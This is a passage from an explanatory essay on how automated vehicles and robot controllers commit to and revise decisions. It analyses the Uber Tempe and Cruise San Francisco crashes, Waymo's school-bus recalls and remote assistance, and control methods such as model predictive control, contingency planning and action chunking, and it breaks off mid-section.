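5. Change the car's plan if the predicted path crossed its own.

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. The data recorded in the car show how often this happened:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
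|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
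| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

None of these predictions has her walking across the road. The car slowed in the last few seconds, from 44.8 to 43.2 mph by the last row, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later that plan was no longer possible.

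The program was a cautious agent by Tileworld's standards, because it reconsidered continually. A new classification could change its prediction within a tenth of a second, but the program accumulated almost no evidence. The threat sensor from the first section, which acts at seven net threat readings, would have a similar problem if a fault reset its count to zero after every six readings. It could never act, however real the threat was and however often it took a reading.

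If the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions, a straight line through two points on her path would, by a rough calculation, have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the median, the strip that divides the road. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the median, going by the NTSB's lane widths. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walk of about 1.8 metres per second. At that pace she would reach the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software first placed her partly in it, and be well inside it when the car arrived.

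The rule may have made some sense, since a new label can mean that the sensors have picked up a different object. But her recorded positions did not depend on the label, and Uber's software discarded them when the label changed. Wray and Laird's software instead discarded a conclusion when the facts supporting it changed.

Keeping the history might not have been enough, though. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the classification stayed at "bicycle" and the history was building up again. In that time Herzberg must have moved nearly 2 metres sideways, yet the system still predicted that she was riding along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal it had assigned her than to her movement.

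The software also had no suitable goal to assign. It did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It might predict a crossing from someone's movement if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, but it never did so with Herzberg. Updating could not produce the right answer because the software's possible explanations barely included a person crossing mid-block.

Uber had prepared its operators for jaywalkers, even though its software was not designed to account for them. The operators' training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on that stretch of Mill Avenue, which has no pavement, though a concert nearby probably raised the number.

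### One second of action suppression

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally registered an imminent collision. It did not brake, because of a feature called *action suppression*.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) of more than 5 m/s³. The jerk limit was stricter in practice, because braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³. Almost any hazard that called for a sudden stop would therefore count as an emergency.

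When the software detected an emergency, it held back any braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the operator had not done so and the hazard remained, one of two things happened:

- If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as they allowed.
- If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

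Uber told investigators that it added the pause because of false alarms. The worry was reasonable, because a system in development will sometimes detect a hazard that isn't there, and braking hard for it can cause a crash. In the eighteen months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking contributed to any of these. METRO Magazine, reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings in 2018, gave Uber's aim as reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

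But the pause made the test that followed it harder to pass. An emergency was by definition a situation that needed more than the permitted braking, and one second later the car would be nearly 20 metres closer and would need to brake harder still. It could pass the test only if the hazard had eased during the pause, perhaps because the person had moved away, or if the first calculation had been wrong. If a real hazard persisted, the rules prevented the car from braking hard.

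They did so because the car was not allowed to brake hard just to soften a crash. If full braking within the limits could reduce the impact speed from 39 mph to 20 but not prevent the crash, the car would only slow gradually. The NTSB gives no separate reason for this rule. The rule fits the fear of false alarms, but it makes no distinction between fast and slow collisions, even though pedestrians are far more likely to survive slow ones. The NTSB concluded that the rule increased the risk of testing on public roads.

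The car did not alert the operator when the one-second pause began. According to the final report, the alert came only when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that it came at the start. Uber's design relied on operators to be watching already, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to recognise a real emergency unaided. An alert at the start of the pause would also have sounded for every false alarm the pause was meant to filter out, and operators might have learned to ignore it. But a needless beep does much less harm than needless hard braking, so it would have made sense to set a lower threshold for the alert than for the brakes. In this crash, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably still have come too late.

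### What braking could have achieved

The table below uses the recorded speeds to estimate roughly what the car could have done at each stage. It compares braking that builds up from zero within Uber's two limits against immediate braking at 9 m/s² (0.92 g), which the police determined the car could manage on that road. The estimates assume that the brakes respond without delay and that Herzberg is at the point of impact whenever the car gets there. The distance at 3.9 seconds is the NTSB's, and the others are sums of speed multiplied by time, working back from the impact.

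| Braking begins (seconds before impact) | Distance to the point of impact | Within Uber's limits | At 9 m/s² immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 74 m | Stops 32 m short | Stops 52 m short |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Stops 6 m short | Stops 26 m short |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Hits her at 13 m/s | Stops 7 m short |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Hits her at 15.5 m/s | Stops less than 2 m short |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Hits her at about 17 m/s | Hits her at about 16 m/s |

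In the actual crash, the car hit her at 17.4 m/s (39 mph). On these assumptions, it passed the last point at which it could stop within Uber's limits about 2.2 seconds before impact, a second before the software recognised the emergency. It passed the last point at which it could physically stop about 1.1 seconds before impact, just after the pause had begun. The final column's figure for 1.2 seconds is too optimistic, because real brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, and the car travels almost 2 metres in each tenth.

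Action suppression was therefore not the only obstacle. Without it, but with the jerk limit still in force, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 15.5 m/s, with about four-fifths of the energy of the actual impact. If the car could also have braked at its permitted 7 m/s² immediately, it would have reached her at about 8 m/s, with a fifth of the energy. It would also have arrived nearly half a second later, by which time she would have walked most of a metre further. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, so she was already more than halfway across its path. Even braking too late to stop the car might therefore have let her get clear, or nearly clear.

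Volvo found the same effect when it simulated its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20, the car missed her because slowing gave her time to pass, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

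Uber disabled Volvo's system because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two computers. Disabling it left the operator as the only safeguard in the car that could still brake hard.

### The operator and automation complacency

Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez was looking down at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before impact. Her final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. According to the streaming company's records, her phone was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that the phone was in her bag and that she had been attending to the tablet operators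 used to log events, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

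The Board allowed that even a careful driver might have missed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still leaving a bend. At 3.9 seconds, the car was on the straight and she would have been in plain view. The Board calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped short of her. It seems to have subtracted the roughly two seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact. That limit is too strict, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one moving at constant speed. Based on stopping distance, the driver had about 2.6 seconds.

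That is enough for someone who is watching the road and expects to brake, but slightly less than the minimum in the studies Viteznik cites of drivers taking over from automated cars. How early Herzberg was visible is also uncertain. In a police re-enactment, an officer saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. I think the Board was about right to say that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

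*Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, typically because it so rarely fails. It differs from automation bias in that a complacent supervisor may not be looking at all. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency from air traffic control, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a cruise ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making automation more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Each uneventful lap made looking away seem safe, much as landing safely after an unstable approach makes such approaches seem safe to pilots.

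In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes about human error in accidents, argues that this evidence should have led the Board to a different conclusion. He says the Board described Vasquez's inattention as the predictable result of her job but still named her as the probable cause. He suspects that investigators give that label to whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident, even when others had far more time. Uber had months to plan for inattentive operators, while Vasquez had a few seconds to react. Green also doubts that every normal driver would have avoided the crash.

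Green is persuasive about Uber. In late 2017 the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Supervisors could have used camera footage to see what operators were doing, but they seldom checked it. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year, which suggests that the problem went well beyond one person. But Green's argument applies better to a wandering mind than to watching a television show, because an operator can leave a phone switched off even though nobody can concentrate perfectly for 73 laps. Both the operator's choice and Uber's design were necessary for the crash to happen as it did, and ranking one above the other seems to add little.

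Vasquez's part in the crash is also a poor test of whether people reassess. When she looked up, she had about one second left, and the crash was already unavoidable or about to become so. She may have been willing to change course, but for most of the time that mattered she hadn't seen anything that would give her a reason to. Uber had made the operator responsible for noticing the software's mistakes, in a job that made people likely to stop watching.

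### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later. By then it had altered nearly every rule involved:

| At the time of the crash | After the changes |
|---|---|
| A new classification discarded the tracking history | The software uses all earlier positions, whatever the classification |
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Jaywalking is a possible goal |
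| One-second pause before emergency braking | No pause |
| No hard braking merely to soften a crash | Hard braking allowed |
| Jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Switched on |
| One operator, with rare checks of video | Two operators, and a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds |

The higher jerk limit cuts the time needed to reach 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. Uber also said that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, compared with 29 metres at the Tempe car's speed, so it can wait much longer for better evidence before braking hard. A low rate of false alarms in those tests would therefore not guarantee a low rate at 45 mph.

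Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, the company said the new version would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber said the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash. Uber produced these results itself, using software its engineers had revised knowing how the old version had failed. The new version also included other changes, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

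The claim is still plausible. Four seconds before impact, the car could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking at about 2.6 m/s², well under half Uber's threshold for emergency braking. Neither the one-second pause nor the ban on braking to soften a crash would have applied at that rate.

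## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: a fallback carried out on a wrong classification

Most of Uber's changes after the Tempe crash concerned the seconds before a collision. In San Francisco five years later, a driverless Cruise car made its worst decision after it had hit a pedestrian and stopped. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to drive again with her underneath.

The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate, and released redacted versions of their reports in January 2024. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline and is the source of most of the times and speeds below. Koopman, a safety engineer, advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

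### From the first impact to the final stop

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
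|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. It is moving at 18.4 mph. |
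| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. The software labels the collision a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 3.8 | Her body holds the car back, and the left front wheel spins. |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault and starts to slow the car. |
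| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest, about 20 feet from where it first stopped. |

When it released the findings, Cruise wrote that the car had "unavoidably" struck her. But Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The software commanded the brakes about half a second later than that. A human driver could hardly have reacted in the 0.78 seconds available, but might have braked earlier, on seeing the Nissan hit someone in the next lane. By a rough calculation, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped about 7 metres short.

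The software did not slow the robotaxi in response to the Nissan's collision with the woman. Almost two seconds before the collision, the software's predicted paths for the two were already consistent with one, but it did not account for that possibility.

### How a collision label selected the manoeuvre

A *fallback manoeuvre* is a pre-programmed action, such as stopping or pulling over, that a system takes when its normal plan fails. A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so it must be able to stop safely on its own. The industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that some other action may be safer.

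Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator a month after the crash, explains how its software chose a fallback after a collision. In outline, it went through these steps:

1. Detect that a collision has happened.
2. Classify it by who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact, and how severe it seemed.
3. Use the classification to choose between pulling over out of traffic and staying put.
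4. Carry out the choice.

After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but the software recorded a side impact. It also rated the collision as minor, according to an employee's notes reproduced in software engineer Dan Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report. The planned response to a minor collision was to pull over. That rule is reasonable for a real side scrape, because whoever touched the car is beside it, not in front. Moving out of traffic also makes another vehicle less likely to hit the stopped car.

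The label was wrong because the software inferred the type of impact from the positions of objects it had been tracking just before. It last classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. She was so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid much of her from the lidar, and the software lost track of her just when it needed her position to label the impact. The Tempe failure was different, because that software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed.

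Even with the wrong label, the car had nowhere to pull over to, because it was already in the outermost lane. An error in its map kept the software from detecting this. Exponent considered the side-impact label the main cause of the pull-over and the map error a contributing factor.

### Evidence during the pull-over

The car moved for about seven seconds after its first stop, and the woman's feet and lower legs were in view of the left side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

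According to Luu's notes, the spinning wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the car's systems misdiagnosed as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The car then entered a degraded mode, in which it slows gradually to a stop. Without the misdiagnosis, it might have continued for up to 100 feet, the distance its programming allowed it to travel while looking for a place to pull over.

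So the software could abandon a pull-over once it had begun. It used the wheel data to check whether the car was fit to drive, much as a safety monitor would, but not to reconsider what kind of collision the car had been in. Wheel slip on its own may well suggest a faulty sensor, but wheel slip four seconds after a collision with a pedestrian whom the sensors no longer detect suggests that she may be under the car.

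The car had not passed a point of no return either, because braking at 7 m/s² from 7.7 mph would have stopped it in less than a metre at any moment during the pull-over. The software already had a "frontal impact" label, so ordinary updating from one label to another would have been enough to keep the car still. It would probably have needed something closer to model revision to recognise that someone was trapped underneath, but it could have stopped without recognising that.

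### The careful driver and the driver who fled

Exponent accepted that an alert driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver who has hit someone and lost sight of her has reason enough to stay put and get out to look. Cruise's software required positive evidence of a person to stay put, and moved off when it had none.

Many drivers are not careful, including one in this crash. The Nissan's driver hit the woman first, braked only afterwards and fled, and the police considered that driver the most at fault. Drivers who stay at the scene can also misjudge, by rolling forward or reversing in a panic before they know where the injured person is.

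Robotaxis may also hit fewer people. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the chief safety officer of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how well the cars behave in the ten seconds after they hit someone. Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles when the crash happened, so on that estimate the chance of at least one such collision by then was between 5% and 40%. The recall filing doesn't compare this rate with how often human drivers drag someone after hitting them.

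The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that people reliably stop and look. It is less convincing as a defence of the design. A driver who flees breaks a rule that most people accept, whereas Cruise's car was following its rules, and all 950 copies of the software had the same fault. (That also made the fault much easier to correct than a bad habit among 950 drivers.)

Cruise's employees had far longer to reconsider than either the car or the Nissan's driver, but they did little better. On the night of the crash, the communications team prepared a statement for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again. Three hours later, senior leaders discussed whether to correct the company's public account and decided that changing an agreed statement would damage their credibility.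 Staff kept repeating the claim to journalists and did not remove it until 13 October. They had the full video and enough time to correct the claim, so neither a lack of evidence nor a point of no return can explain why they kept to it.

### The recall and the case for staying put

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. In the recall that followed, Cruise updated the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. The company said a car with the update would have stayed where it was on 2 October.

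As the filing describes it, the remedy changes the car's default manoeuvre after similar collisions. The filing doesn't claim that the new software can tell when someone is under the car, or that it would reconsider a wrong classification given later evidence.

A different default can still be a large improvement, as the adaptive agent's formula from Tileworld shows. Suppose somebody is under the car in only one of every thousand cases where the software would pull over after a collision. Waiting ten seconds for a person to check is then worthwhile if dragging someone is more than a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane for ten more seconds, which it surely is. This assumes the person would notice the problem. In this crash, remote staff had a connection within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped. One of them reported seeing the woman flung onto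 the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but by then the car was already pulling over.

Staying put can also cause harm, because other traffic may hit the car or an ambulance may be unable to get past it. San Francisco officials had complained for months about Cruise cars that stopped in the road and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the road quickly. He still recommends that cars wait briefly for remote help after any collision.

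### Stopping and asking a person

Current robotaxis have that option for many kinds of uncertainty. *Remote assistance* is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car. Usually the car stops, sends a question to an agent and uses the answer in its own planning. The agent doesn't steer, and nobody needs to watch each car continuously.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows a better order of events than Cruise's. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school braked but hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out between stopped vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, says the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. Koopman found no sign that Cruise's remote staff made such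 a call. The girl had minor injuries and had already walked to the kerb herself, so the agent had an easier decision than Cruise's staff would have faced.

A car can ask for help only if its software detects the uncertainty and stops the car in time. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software that sometimes detected a hazard without stopping. On faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane that it possibly couldn't cross and only slow down, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator.

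### Robotaxis that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

American school buses extend a stop arm and flash red lights while children get on or off. Drivers in Texas and other states must stop and wait until the signals are off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a bus with these signals on from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation, the car "initially stopped", then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

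Waymo traced a series of such cases to its software, explaining in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped for a bus, or were about to, could set off again while the bus's signals were still on. One of the software's goals was to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited, the software could classify the car as obstructing the bus or another such vehicle, and drive on to get out of its way. The goal had been in the software for some time, but it caused this behaviour only after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

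These cars therefore contradict the common answer that machines can't reconsider a commitment. They committed to a stop, reconsidered it and wrongly reversed it. A bolder agent, in Tileworld's sense, would have waited until the stop arm folded away. That November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars to give waiting for a bus priority over keeping out of the way. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

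The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the violations NHTSA has examined happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. Austin's school district has recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The report doesn't say whether the software or a person decided to proceed.

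In another Austin case, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on a wide, undivided road. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

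The car correctly stopped, registered uncertainty and sent the remote agent the right question. Its software then treated the agent's wrong answer as sufficient to proceed. The preliminary report doesn't cover what the agent could see, or whether the software still took its own camera images into account after the reply. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria allowed either the software or a remote agent to decide that a car could pass a stopped bus.

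Human drivers at the scene did no better. Four other vehicles passed the bus while the robotaxi waited, and a fifth followed the robotaxi past it. Their drivers presumably had a direct view of the lights and stop arms covered by the car's query.

In Wald's test, the result depends heavily on how much weight the software gives such an answer. Suppose the car's camera data made it 90% likely that the signals were active, and the software treated agents as right 99 times in 100. A single "No" would reduce the odds that the signals were active from 9:1 to 1:11, a probability of about 8%. That is still far too high a risk for driving past children when the car could wait a minute or so for the bus to leave. A second agent's "No" would bring the probability below 0.1%, but only if the two had judged independently. If both were looking at the same unclear picture, the second answer would add very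 little, just as the four later missile warnings added little to Petrov's first.

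## Robot controllers that plan again while they act

A stopped robotaxi can wait for a remote agent's answer, but a machine in the middle of a movement may have only a few tenths of a second. Engineers therefore also try to design control loops that can revise a decision during the movement. Their methods differ in which parts of the decision can be revised, and how quickly.

### Receding-horizon control

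*Receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control, makes a new plan in every cycle by solving an optimisation problem. Let x be the state of the machine (its position and speed, say), u a command to its motors and brakes, and n the number of steps in the plan. The controller searches for the commands u₀ to uₙ₋₁ that minimise

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + V(xₙ)

under these conditions:

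- **Starting point:** x₀ is the state that the sensors have just measured.
- **Motion:** xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where f is a formula for how the machine responds to a command.
- **Limits:** every uₖ is something the motors and brakes can do, and no xₖ overlaps the predicted position of a known object at step k.

The function ℓ scores each step, for example by adding up lost time and harsh braking, and V scores the place where the plan ends. The control loop is then short:

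1. Measure the state, and take the latest list of objects from the perception software.
2. Solve the optimisation problem.
3. Carry out u₀ only.
4. Return to step 1, with the plan now reaching one step further ahead.

Suppose a delivery robot has to get round a box. The route to the left is 10.4 metres long and the route to the right is 10.6 metres, so the robot steers left. If a person then steps into the gap on the left, that route breaks one of the limits, and the robot steers right in the next cycle. It needs no special rule for changing course because it had committed to only one step of the left-hand route.

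If the robot's measurements are off by 20 or 30 centimetres, it may also switch repeatedly between left and right, like the heater that chatters. A penalty for changing sides, such as half a metre of extra distance, prevents this by acting as a reversal threshold.

In this optimisation problem, the controller recalculates only the commands in each cycle. ℓ, V, f and the limits stay as the engineers wrote them, and the perception software supplies the list of objects. If that software leaves a pedestrian off the list, the controller will plan as if she weren't there, twenty times a second. Perception software normally adds objects as it detects them, but replanning doesn't check the list for missing objects. It doesn't change the objective either. Waymo had to change the priority of two goals to stop its cars driving past school buses, and replanning more often under the old priority would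 not have helped.

### Contingency planning

Replanning is also of little use once every remaining option is bad. *Contingency planning* guards against this by accepting a move only if a safe stop remains available after it. In outline:

1. Keep a stored plan that brings the machine safely to a stop from its present state.
2. Take the next move proposed by the main planner.
3. Look for a safe stop that starts from where that move would leave the machine.
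4. If there is one, make the move and store the new stopping plan in place of the old one.
5. If there is none, or the search takes too long, carry out the stored plan.

A machine that starts with a safe stopping plan will always have one, because every move it accepts comes with a new plan, and it keeps the old plan when it rejects a move. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such methods, describes systems that can revert at any time to their most recently computed safe path. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions designs that fall back on a stored safe plan when the check runs out of time. Machines designed this way stop when they can't decide, whereas Uber's software in Tempe delayed braking while it checked whether a hazard was real.

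Contingency planning can slow a machine down before there is any evidence of a hazard. Suppose a parked lorry hides everything more than 20 metres ahead of a car that brakes at 7 m/s² and checks its plan every tenth of a second. The car can go no faster than about 16 m/s (58 km/h) if it is to stop for a stationary obstacle behind the lorry, because it would travel 1.6 metres before the next check, leaving 18.4 metres to brake. It would have to go slower still if someone might run out towards it.

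The guarantee depends on the software's predictions. If the software predicts that a pedestrian will stand still, it will accept moves that leave too little room to stop if she steps into the robot's path. The guarantee also depends on what the engineers count as safe. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so its stored plan has to end in something it can keep doing, such as circling. Cruise's car carried out a fallback that was unsafe with a woman trapped underneath it.

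### Half a second without looking

Both methods need formulas for how the world responds and for what counts as a good result, and these are hard to write for a task like folding a crumpled shirt. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give this as a reason receding-horizon control is difficult to apply in unstructured settings. Many robot arms instead run a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It learns the movements mostly from recordings of people operating the robot.

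Such models are slow, so most of them generate *action chunks*, short sequences of movements produced all at once. One of them, *π0* (2024), plans again after 25 actions on robots that take 50 actions a second. The robot therefore acts for half a second without new observations, while a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 metres. On arms that take 20 actions a second, it plans again after 16 actions, or 0.8 seconds, in which the person covers 1.2 metres.

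The robot's reaction can take even longer than that, because the model needs time to compute. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the delay between a sudden event and the robot's response. If the robot pauses while the model computes, the delay ranges from the time of one computation, when the event comes just before the robot looks again, to the time of two computations plus the chunk, when the event comes just after a look. With π0's computing time of 73 milliseconds and half-second chunks, the delay is between 0.07 and 0.65 seconds, with an average of 0.36. In the worst case, the person walks almost a metre before the robot responds.

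The robot's average delay is no longer than the 300 to 400 milliseconds in the people who watched moving dots. But those people kept taking in new evidence throughout, while the robot takes in no new images for most of the interval.

Only the motors' own control loop responds during a chunk. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, explain that this loop can run up to 1,000 times a second, but that it only holds the position the model commanded. If the arm meets an unexpected obstacle, the loop pushes harder until the obstacle gives way or the motors reach a limit. So if a person walks into the arm, the loop responds very quickly but does not replan the movement.

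### Why robots use chunks

Robots use chunks partly because computing is slow, and partly to keep to one strategy for a while. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bidirectional Decoding* that people who demonstrate a task use different strategies. Some reach round an obstacle to the left and others to the right. A model that has learned from both, and chooses afresh at every step, may start left, switch to the right and switch back.

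Pauses cause a similar problem, which Liu and colleagues reproduced in a very simple simulation. A demonstrator moves along a line of eleven positions and waits in the middle for several steps. A model that sees only its current position can't tell how long it has already waited. The researchers trained models that planned again after different numbers of actions, and measured how far each model's pattern of pauses differed from the demonstrator's (lower is better):

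| Chance that a forward step fails | New plan after 1 action | After 5 actions | After 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.03 | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1.43 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

In this simulation, long chunks did best when every step worked, and constant replanning did best when many steps failed. Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld showed a similar pattern, but there much of the harm from reconsidering came from the time it took. In the chunk simulation, reconsidering would do harm even if it took no time, because the model doesn't take its earlier choice into account when it makes the next one.

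In a more realistic test, a simulated robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target while the researchers added random errors to its movements. Liu and colleagues also tried the compromise that gives their paper its name, in which the old plan influences the new one but does not determine it. At every step, the program generates a batch of candidate chunks. It favours those close to the plan it chose one step earlier, and those that resemble the output of a well-trained model more than that of a half-trained one.

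| Method | Success, no added errors | Moderate errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chunks, no replanning within a chunk | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| New chunk at every step | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Bidirectional Decoding at every step | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Bidirectional Decoding improved on plain replanning in every column but roughly doubled the computing time. Without added errors, it was still about ten percentage points worse than ordinary chunks, so it only reduces the trade-off.

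The researchers also had a real arm pick up a cup while someone pulled the cup away on a string. The arm's model had learned only from stationary cups. Over 20 attempts with each method, Bidirectional Decoding succeeded at least twice as often as any other. Twenty attempts is a small number, but the difference is large. With ordinary chunks, the arm often failed even to approach the moving cup. With plain replanning, it reacted to the movement but was jittery when it tried to grasp the cup.

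### Computing the next chunk during the current one

A robot can avoid pausing if it computes the next chunk of actions while it carries out the current one. But the new chunk may not fit the movement already under way. The old chunk might go over an obstacle and the new one under it, and switching between them halfway would jerk the arm.

Black and colleagues call their solution *real-time chunking*. It works as follows:

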